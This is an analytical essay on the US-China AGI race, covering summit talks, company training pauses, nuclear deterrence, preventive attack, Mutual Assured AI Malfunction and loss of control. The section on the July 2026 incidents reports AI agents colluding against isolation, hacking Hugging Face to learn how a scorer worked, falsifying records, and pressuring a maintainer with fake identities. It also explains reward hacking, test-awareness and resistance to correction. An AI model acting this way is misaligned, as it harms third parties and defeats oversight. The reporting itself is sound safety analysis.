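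Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, but VOA reports that no written statement included this. In its account of the meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz. TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding.

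Trump's position is unclear. In Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*, he says both leaders want reasonable safety rules, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

The talks show that two governments can compete over AI and still discuss its dangers, which would be pointless if a strict version of the inevitability claim were true. But discussing the dangers is much easier than stopping development. Like the talks, the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up did not limit any weapons. The test ban followed within two months, but negotiators had been working towards a ban since 1958. No comparable negotiation over AGI has begun in public.

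### The pauses of 2026

Frontier developers showed more restraint than governments in 2026, at least for a few weeks. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account, says the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic also reported, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

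In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering other training and tool use by its most capable models. It promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These decisions contradict the simplest form of the inevitability claim, that no competitor can risk stopping. Both companies stopped some work without a treaty or law requiring it. But each was responding to failures in its own systems, and each could start again whenever it chose. A pause of several weeks is also weak evidence that a company would stop for two years while a rival carried on. In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would not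 pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a more organised slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company has to slow down to do this, but the proposals that would slow development depend on competitors' cooperation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta soon suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, even though Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

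The companies' behaviour fits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma. Some of the leading competitors say they would prefer a slower pace if others joined them, and they have taken the steps they can take alone. It is harder to know whether they mean it, because a company that expects others to refuse can publicly call for restraint without expecting to slow down.

### The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons

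In November 2026, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and agreed that a group of governmental experts should spend two years drawing up an international instrument on autonomous weapons, A News reports. The experts may recommend that it be legally binding, but the conference did not commit to this. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded states that 163 countries had supported a UN resolution in favour of negotiations the month before.

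About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument but could not win enough support.

The ban on blinding lasers is part of the same convention, so the comparison is unusually direct. The consensus rule did not prevent that ban in 1995, when the major powers had little use for the weapon. Autonomous weapons are much more useful to them. Khaama Press notes that weapons with autonomous functions are already raising concerns in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Support from 163 countries could not overcome opposition from some of the states most likely to build the weapons.

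This is good evidence that armies will go on acquiring autonomous weapons for some years, but weaker evidence about AGI, which no army has yet used and which might endanger its owner as well as its enemies. An AGI agreement would also need far fewer countries to sign at first. If the United States and China agreed on limits and could check them, the limits would cover most of the companies now able to build AGI. If either refused, a vote of 163 countries in favour would not be enough.

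## Would winning the race make a country safer?

The first country to build AGI would probably become richer and better armed, but it would still be vulnerable to any rival with well-hidden nuclear weapons. It might also be attacked before it finished building AGI. Supporters of racing believe instead that the winner could dominate everyone else and that nobody would stop it in time.

### Why nuclear weapons protect the loser

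A country has a second-strike force if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities. The United States, Russia and China keep missiles on submarines to protect them from such an attack, and Russia and China also move some around on trucks.

James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, uses North Korea to show how much protection nuclear weapons give. North Korea's population is about 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before 1945, a determined great power could have conquered such a country unless another great power defended it. Today an invasion would be too dangerous, and even with a far larger arsenal, America has not persuaded North Korea to stop building bombs. Fearon concludes that economic growth from AGI, however fast, would not enable a country to take much territory from a nuclear power.

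He compares wars between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. An American lead in AGI would therefore not settle a dispute over something that mattered more to China.

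*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most ways, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecked their power grids, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. Only a "strategic monopoly" would remove that fear and so give the state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power.

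### Could AGI disarm a nuclear power?

An AGI might find hidden weapons by combining data from satellites, underwater microphones and other sensors. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide. The attacker would then have to destroy almost everything at once. Suppose a country has 100 submarines, trucks and bombers that carry nuclear weapons, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 100 is

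0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

If the chance of destroying each target is 99.9%, the probability of destroying them all rises to about 90%, which leaves nearly one chance in ten that at least one survives. A single submarine can carry a dozen or more nuclear missiles.

Fearon points out that even an AGI could not reliably estimate these chances in advance, because the attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could rehearse it. The defender could also add decoys or keep its bombers in the air. He passes on a suggestion that missile submarines could operate in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, out of reach of the forces that hunt them.

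An attacker with a leak-proof missile shield would not need to find every enemy weapon. But a shield that stopped 99% of 1,000 warheads would still let ten through. Aschenbrenner's thousands of interceptors for each missile might overcome decoys, but they would not stop a bomb that arrived by another route. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon thinks American missile defences are part of the reason.

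A cyberattack might disable the systems that leaders use to give launch orders. This is perhaps the most natural use of an advanced AI, because software doesn't have to be built in a factory. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also disconnect their most important systems from outside networks and rely on printed codes, though some orders have to travel by radio.

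Cyberattacks could make war more or less likely. Rendall and colleagues fear that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its systems, and both sides would expect to win. Fearon notes that if both sides suspected hidden intrusions, both would lose confidence in complicated operations, which would make starting a war less attractive.

Rendall and colleagues also raise a more basic doubt about Fearon's case. They suggest that people asking whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon replies that some limits apply to any intelligence. For example, if a general chose a route of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI could predict it before the order went out. He adds that if AGI could do anything, racing to build it would still be a mistake, because nobody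 could safely trust even their own government with such power. The sensible policy would then be to stop everyone from building it.

Fearon's argument is a good answer to people who want to race, but it does not prove that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence. It is most convincing for AGI near the human level and for large, well-hidden arsenals. It is weaker for a country with few weapons, or for the months before new countermeasures are ready.

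### From a good idea to a working weapon

A country might also win by using AGI to invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, but it could not fight with designs alone. If an AGI worked out how to coordinate a huge swarm of drones, people would still have to build the factories, test the drones, write new tactics and train the troops. Fearon thinks the greatest military benefit may go to whichever country uses AGI to make its arms industry more efficient, a task that is partly political. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise treats reaching AGI first and gaining military power from AI as separate races.

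Delay matters because the winner's lead may be short. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be decisive. But if an army needed five years to put a new weapon into service, a rival two years behind would have its own AGI three years before the weapon was ready. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND who also wrote a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, expects armies and economies to need more than a few years to absorb AGI. Cyberweapons would be an exception because armed forces can adopt them faster.

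Theft could reduce the lead further. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, notes in his chapter that RAND researchers found that frontier developers were years away from being able to keep out the most skilled state hackers. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google in 2024. But a thief who copied an AGI would still need chips to run it. With a tenth of the chips, a country could run only about a tenth as many copies. Brundage therefore expects a shortage of compute to be the main constraint on countries that are behind.

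The winner's advantage could be much greater against countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon points to Azerbaijan, which conquered Nagorno-Karabakh partly because it was quick to adopt drones. A country with AGI might make similar gains, or prevent a neighbour from making them. He guesses that once several countries had AGI, it would help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them.

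### Is a fast race safer than a slow one?

Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress toward AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable, because she sees the long wait for it as the most dangerous time. She expects AGI in 15 to 30 years, with less capable systems arriving sooner. She cites the American and Soviet crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba as precedents for the dangers of uncertainty. Once AGI arrived, it might reduce misunderstandings. Before imposing a blockade, for example, a government could use it to estimate how the other side would interpret the move. If rivals used similar forecasting methods, they might at least agree on which actions were most likely to lead to war.

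Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger. He predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost all economically valuable work done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. During the Cold War, governments had decades to develop ideas about deterrence, build contacts between their armed forces and agree on ways to avoid accidents. With AI, the balance of power could change within months or even weeks. Companies and governments in a hurry are also likely to cut corners on safety and security.

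One of the crises Brundage expects is an attack by terrorists who use AI to make a biological weapon. Fearon disagrees with much of the alarm about AGI, but he too worries about individuals and small groups with such weapons, more than about conquest by a great power. Winning the race would not protect a country from such attackers. If they got hold of a model the winner had built, winning might even have made the attack possible.

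Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to see roughly how well their rivals' systems perform and how much computing went into them, but a government racing for military advantage would want to hide both. She concedes that a state that revealed its progress could lose out to one that did not. A short period of uncertainty is also no safer than a long one if each month of it is much more dangerous. Her argument is reasonable for fast progress in the open, but Brundage's is stronger for the secretive government project that Aschenbrenner has in mind.

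### Why a losing state might attack

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. A state that expects to be much weaker later, and cannot rely on its rival's promises, may prefer to fight now. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

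The calculation can be written as a simple inequality. An attack makes sense to a cold-blooded government if

p × q × L > C,

where p is the chance that the rival will otherwise achieve dominance, q is the chance that the attack will prevent this, L is the harm of being dominated, and C is the expected cost of attacking. Suppose L is 100 and q is 50%. If the attack carries a 5% risk of a nuclear war five times as bad as domination, C is 25. When p is 30%, the expected benefit is only 15, so the government holds back. When p rises to 80%, the benefit is 40 and the government attacks. But if q is only 20%, perhaps because the rival could quickly rebuild, the benefit falls to 16 and the attack no longer makes sense. These numbers are invented, but they show why a state in the lead could become less safe as it got closer to winning.

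*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, develops a framework of the factors that affect this risk. It also considers the danger that a state might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for itself. A country that already had AGI, for instance, might attack to keep its monopoly.

According to Import AI, a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, the paper concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Clark sees a dilemma for experts, because explaining AGI to political leaders may help them prepare but may also give them a reason to attack. Mueller similarly stresses that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than its actual capabilities. Even if Fearon is right that AGI cannot disarm a nuclear power, a frightened government could still go to war because it believes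 otherwise.

### What would hold it back

The most obvious obstacle to attacking a rival to stop its research is the risk of nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again to avoid being dominated.

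Doubt about how close the rival is to superintelligence would also discourage an attack. Political leaders may dismiss the idea as science fiction, and if so, they are unlikely to start a war over it. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. By then it might be too late to do anything, so a government would have to either attack on weak evidence or risk waiting too long.

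China may also have better options than bombing American laboratories. Mueller suggests that it could be a "fast follower", letting American companies pay for the breakthrough, stealing what it could and then putting the technology to better use. An attack would destroy research it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might even doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

For these reasons, a preventive war over AGI looks unlikely at present. But the obstacles would weaken if leaders became convinced that a rival was about to win the race and would then be too far ahead to copy.

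### Taiwan's chip factories

A Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI could attack the chip factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. It might hope that this would carry less risk of nuclear retaliation than attacking a data centre in Texas. Because of American export controls, losing the factories might hurt American AI developers more than Chinese ones.

To stop AGI with such an attack, though, China would have to strike years before an American victory, when the evidence for AGI was weakest. Chips that had already left the factory would keep working, so the attack could delay the next generation of AI but not a training run already under way. The attack would also risk war with the United States and cut off chips that Chinese manufacturers need for ordinary electronics.

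AI is more likely to make an existing conflict over Taiwan worse than to start one. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would raise the chances of a crisis there turning into war. Mueller expects that if war broke out for other reasons, either side might attack the other's AI industry. Fearon warns that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an invasion. American bases in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and he recommends protecting conventional forces the same way as nuclear ones, by making them harder to find.

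Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more advanced chips at home. That would protect American AI if Taiwan's chip factories stopped working. But it would take years, and Beijing might wonder whether the United States would still fight for Taiwan if it no longer needed the factories there.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack could prevent a race instead of causing a war. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote their paper. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

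They argue first that one state's attempt to build superintelligence endangers every other state. If that state loses control of the system, all the others are at risk, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project even if they trust its engineers.

Rivals also have the means to sabotage a project, because the huge data centres involved are hard to hide or defend. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, rivals could recruit insiders, hack the project or disrupt the construction. A government that understands this should not try to win outright, because it should expect sabotage if it does.

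The pressure would increase in steps, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an escalation ladder:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Saboteurs secretly slow the project or damage its results.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike those sites physically.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centres or to targets unrelated to AI.

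Governments would try to achieve their aims on the lowest possible step. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that physical strikes will be unnecessary.

They do not expect this arrangement to remain stable on its own. They recommend that each side explain in advance what it would regard as dangerous and how it might respond, so that the other does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They want developers to build large data centres far from cities, and governments to agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that both remained vulnerable. They also want governments to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless states, who might not be deterred.

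Inspections would help states distinguish a superintelligence project from a data centre that runs chatbots. AI systems might eventually carry out some of these inspections and report only whether a site complied with the rules, without revealing its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues see the stand-off as temporary and think it would give states a reason to accept inspections.

The Lowy Institute has published the opposite conclusion, that the advantage of being first is so great that deterrence breaks down and each side rushes to launch an unfinished AGI before the other can. Both arguments assume an enormous prize, but they differ on whether the state in second place would have the time and ability to interfere.

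### The critics and the reply

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer the main criticisms of MAIM. One criticism is that MAIM has no clear red lines, or thresholds that would trigger sabotage. They reply that it has at least one, the point at which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. They add that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be.

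The comparison is only partly helpful, because everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, while automation inside an AI company happens gradually and in private. A rival might be unable to tell whether AI was doing half of the research or all of it. David Abecassis, one of the critics, also warns that the last stage could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, which would leave time to act. They also suggest using inspections to set earlier red lines.

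Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND fear that a government might attack too early because its intelligence about a rival was wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that MAIM would reduce it by encouraging states to open their projects to inspection. They are right that rivals would misjudge each other even without MAIM, but a mistaken estimate does more harm if the government that makes it has already prepared to attack.

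MAIM also places awkward demands on security. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their models from terrorists, but the stand-off relies on rival governments being able to spy on and disrupt them. It would be very hard to secure a laboratory against all other thieves while leaving it vulnerable to Chinese intelligence.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would deter anyone. Rehman and his colleagues argue that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival stops it, so it may as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 and the project costs 10. Even with an 80% chance of sabotage, racing is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 on average, while stopping is worth 0. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by one of the RAND critics, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear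 weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if a state raced anyway. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might avoid the riskiest methods in the hope of being left alone. If it refused to negotiate and carried on, its rivals would learn that it was determined to dominate them. This is a sensible defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, which is a less ambitious goal than deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt, though, that any state would persist against such a strong response.

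The most serious criticism is that sabotage could escalate into war. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that trying to dominate the world is the real act of aggression, and that stopping it can be self-defence. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But China, unlike Iran, could respond with a nuclear attack.

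They also say that it is unfair to judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, because MAIM works by stopping a project from succeeding, not by punishing an attack. For the same reason, they argue, it would work even if nobody could identify the saboteur. But this difference also makes MAIM more dangerous, because it may require states to sabotage each other repeatedly, whereas nuclear deterrence succeeds as long as nobody uses the weapons. If a government's training run failed because of an ordinary fault, the government might blame a rival and retaliate.

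The criticisms do not show that MAIM is worse than an unrestrained race. If governments will consider sabotage anyway, they would do better to discuss limits, keep data centres away from cities and allow some inspections. These measures would be worth having even if the theory of deterrence behind them were wrong.

### Protection that does not depend on winning

A country can also make itself safer without trying to finish first. Mueller describes three ways to discourage a preventive attack. It can protect its AI industry, for example by keeping spare facilities so that no single strike would be crippling, but this is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. It can threaten retaliation, which may be cheaper but works poorly against secret sabotage, since the victim may not know whom to punish. Or it can reassure its rival by being more open or sharing some of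 the technology, though a government racing for dominance can hardly do this convincingly.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to prioritize avoiding disaster over winning the race or slowing it down. It recommends building a more resilient AI industry and finding better ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. Jackson makes the related argument that a country should judge its success by the benefits left after accidents and misuse, so managing risk is part of competing well.

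These measures take money and attention that could go into faster research. Supporters of racing can object that spare data centres would be little help if China gained complete dominance. But the nuclear deterrent would be the main obstacle to such dominance, so this objection is a reason to protect it. Well-hidden submarines and secure communications would be valuable to the United States whichever country built AGI first.

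## Would racing make loss of control more likely?

Racing would probably make loss of control more likely, because a developer in a hurry has less time to find out what its system will do. Well-hidden submarines protect a country from its rivals, but they don't protect it from its own AI. No one knows how much racing would increase the risk, which matters because a government might accept a small increase to avoid defeat. Supporters of racing argue that the country in front would have time to be careful.

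### How training by reward can go wrong

In reinforcement learning, one of the main ways to train AI, a system tries many actions, a person or program scores the results, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The score only approximates what the designers want. For example, a system rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests can earn the reward by writing good code or by altering the tests. If nobody notices that it altered the tests, training makes it more likely to cheat again.

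Even a well-designed score leaves a problem because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, training rewards what a system does, while its reasons for doing it remain largely unknown. A system that always follows the rules can earn the same score as one that follows them only when it expects a check, and the two may behave differently only after release. Frontier models can now often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour, which makes testing a less reliable way to tell the two apart.

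A very capable AI system might resist correction whatever its goal was, because most goals are easier to achieve with more money, computing power and access, and almost none can be achieved once the system is switched off. It would not need malice or consciousness to become dangerous in this way. Experts disagree about how likely this is. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also cite Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

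### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an independent testing organisation, and a scientist from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

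OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Some falsified parts of the record of their actions, apparently to fool the scorer rather than people.

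Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found similar behaviour in its own cyber tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person in charge of it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

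Both cases are strong evidence that systems trained by reward can break rules in pursuit of a goal, and in OpenAI's case the agents knew they were doing so. Neither was a permanent loss of control. AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of the first alert, but OpenAI's problem lasted longer. According to the company, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

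The investigation showed how hard it is to oversee such behaviour. Wijk and colleagues could not read all of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators took some time to notice errors the agents had made, and they could not rule out that the agents had lied. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

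### Was commercial pressure to blame?

These documents do not show that competition caused either incident. The outside investigators and OpenAI agreed on a scope that left out the company's safeguards and how training had produced the behaviour. AISI has no product to sell, yet its tests went wrong too, so this kind of failure can happen without a commercial race.

AISI's explanation does support the narrower point that testers can fall behind as models improve. AISI had given the agents open access to the internet, a risk it had considered acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". In a race, new models would arrive faster, and testers would have to revisit such judgements more often.

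The test conditions were also unusual, because both organisations had switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that compared the two cases with a similar disclosure by Anthropic, notes that the causes differed and that none of the incidents happened in ordinary commercial use. This is more reassuring for a business that uses a chatbot than for an army, which might remove the same filters to build a cyberweapon.

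Still, the incidents provide little direct evidence about military systems or AGI. Neither involved a military system, and the agents were trying to pass a test. The incidents don't show how an AGI would behave over months in command of real military resources.

### From a race to an accident

A race could lead to an accident by shortening the time available for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a case in which racing doubles the speed of development, so researchers would have six months instead of a year to study one generation of models before the next arrived. This reasoning holds if safety research does not speed up as well.

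Supporters of racing think it would speed up safety research, because more capable models give researchers more realistic systems to study and can do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may help with technical problems. But much safety research consists of measuring danger, and a warning is useful only if the developer can stop. Governments also have to pass laws and negotiate agreements, and AI can't speed those up nearly as much.

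There is some evidence that competition also draws people and chips away from safety. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling superintelligence, and it reportedly never gave the team the promised 20% of its compute. Fazl Barez, who studies AI safety at Oxford, told The Independent that capabilities are advancing much faster than safety measures. Neither example proves that a race was the cause, since a company without rivals might also prefer to spend on better products.

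Secrecy is a third problem. A government that feared theft would let fewer outsiders examine its systems and might keep its safety findings from rivals. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR thinks a full inquiry should establish, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months, so a secret project that believed its rival was two months behind would have good reason to refuse one.

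This part of the argument is still mostly a forecast, because companies continue to publish models and OpenAI let in outside investigators. Rendall and colleagues also recall a hopeful precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Military work could make mistakes harder to recognise. Testers treat deception, concealment and attempts to gain access as warning signs, but a cyberweapon is meant to do all three to an enemy. Its operators might struggle to tell a skilful system from a disobedient one. Because wars are rare, designers would also train military systems largely in simulations, and might not see how they behave in real conditions until a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a system built to defeat a powerful adversary has strong incentives to seek power.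 These concerns are plausible, but the public evidence comes from civilian models.

### The least cautious developer

When any one of several developers can release a dangerous system, the most optimistic or careless one decides for everybody. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It can cause an accident even if every developer means well.

Suppose a new kind of system is unsafe, and each developer able to build it has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. With one developer, the chance of a dangerous release is 10%. With five who judge independently, it is

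1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

In practice the figure would probably be lower, because developers use similar tests and read the same research. A race could raise the figure by making each developer less willing to listen when another urges caution. "Racing to the Precipice" likewise finds, using a formal model, that more competitors usually increase the danger.

Supporters of racing can also appeal to the curse. If one country were so far ahead that nobody else could build AGI, fewer developers could make a fatal mistake. But everyone would then depend on that country's judgement, and several companies within it might still be racing each other.

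### "Against racing to AGI"

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is against a country's own interests. They describe five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A misaligned system might take power. People might use an obedient system to dominate others. A rival might start a war to stop them. A series of smaller disruptions might weaken society until it collapsed. Or people might gradually hand over so many decisions that they could not take them back, even though each system did what its users asked.

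Better alignment would directly remove only the first danger. A government that won the race with a perfectly obedient AGI would still face the other four. Safety is therefore more than a technical problem to solve shortly before the end of the race.

A decisive strategic advantage is worth having only if someone remains in control of the AI that provides it. An intelligence explosion might give one country the enormous lead that supporters of racing hope will bring victory, but it would also make that country's AI harder to control. It is therefore one of the most likely ways to lose control. The winner would not necessarily fail, but the risk means that finishing first is worth less than the full value of dominance.

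### The "triple risk"

In a second paper (October 2026), written with Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races runs three risks: it may lose, it may provoke a war, and everyone may lose control of AI. It helps to consider them together because trying to reduce one can increase another. If the United States doubled its efforts, for instance, it would be less likely to lose, but China would have more reason to attack and American engineers would have less time for testing.

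Loss of control also differs from the other two dangers because no state would win. If Chinese engineers lost control of a superintelligence, Americans would be in danger too. Rendall and colleagues conclude that every state has an interest in helping its rivals with safety, even without a treaty. They recommend sharing solutions to alignment and bringing Chinese experts into existing international discussions.

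This advice is sensible, but a military rival may hesitate to follow it because a method that makes AI obey its designers also makes it a more dependable weapon. Governments could more easily share findings about warning signs and accidents than the methods that make their best systems work.

How much a race would add to the danger is a matter of judgement. The physicist Max Tegmark puts the chance of losing control in the next few decades at "way above 50%" if there is an unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. We would also need his estimate for slower development to work out the effect of racing.

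### Would a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He wants the United States to get far enough ahead that it can give up some of its lead to work on alignment.

Whether a lead gives researchers more time for safety work depends on what would happen without a race. Suppose AGI would take ten years at a normal pace, but in a race the leader could finish in four years and its rival in five. If the leader spends its whole lead on safety, AGI arrives after five years, and researchers have half the time they would have had without a race. Aschenbrenner's argument is weak in this case. It is strong if the rival will finish in five years whatever the leader does, because racing then at least allows the more careful country to build AGI first.

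The leader must also know how far ahead it is. Public estimates put American models three to seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but they leave out unreleased systems. A government that believed it was six months ahead, but feared its lead might be only one month, would be unlikely to risk a five-month pause.

The leader must keep its lead during a pause, but frontier developers cannot yet keep out the most skilled state hackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. If a rival steals the leading model, much of the lead disappears.

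Finally, the leader has to choose safety over a bigger lead. President Trump's public statements offer little sign of this. When a reporter asked him in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in Common Dreams. The companies' pauses that year are better evidence that a leader might stop, though they were short and followed failures.

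A company also cannot use a national lead to pause on its own. If American developers are six months ahead of China but only a few weeks apart from each other, one that pauses alone for six months will fall behind its American competitors. The government would have to make them all pause together. It could make such a pause more likely by deciding which test results would require one, before any company or official knew who would lose from it.

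## What happens when AI systems advise on the use of force?

AI advice helps armed forces find and attack targets faster, but there is little public evidence that it improves their decisions. In simulated crises, language models have often chosen to escalate, although how often depends strongly on the rules and wording of each test. Officers can catch bad advice only if they have the time and information to check it.

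Most of the AI that armies use in decisions about force is decision-support software, which analyses, ranks or recommends while a human formally decides. None of it is AGI. But an army that obtained an AGI would probably use it as an adviser before letting it command anything, so current practice gives some idea of how much control people would keep.

### From a sensor to a strike

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. Palantir has since built it into the Maven Smart System, which also supports planning and targeting. More than 100,000 personnel use the system, according to the Pentagon's latest count (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The department's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

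Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes most of the path from raw data to an attack:

1. Maven collects data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals.
2. Image-recognition software marks possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue.
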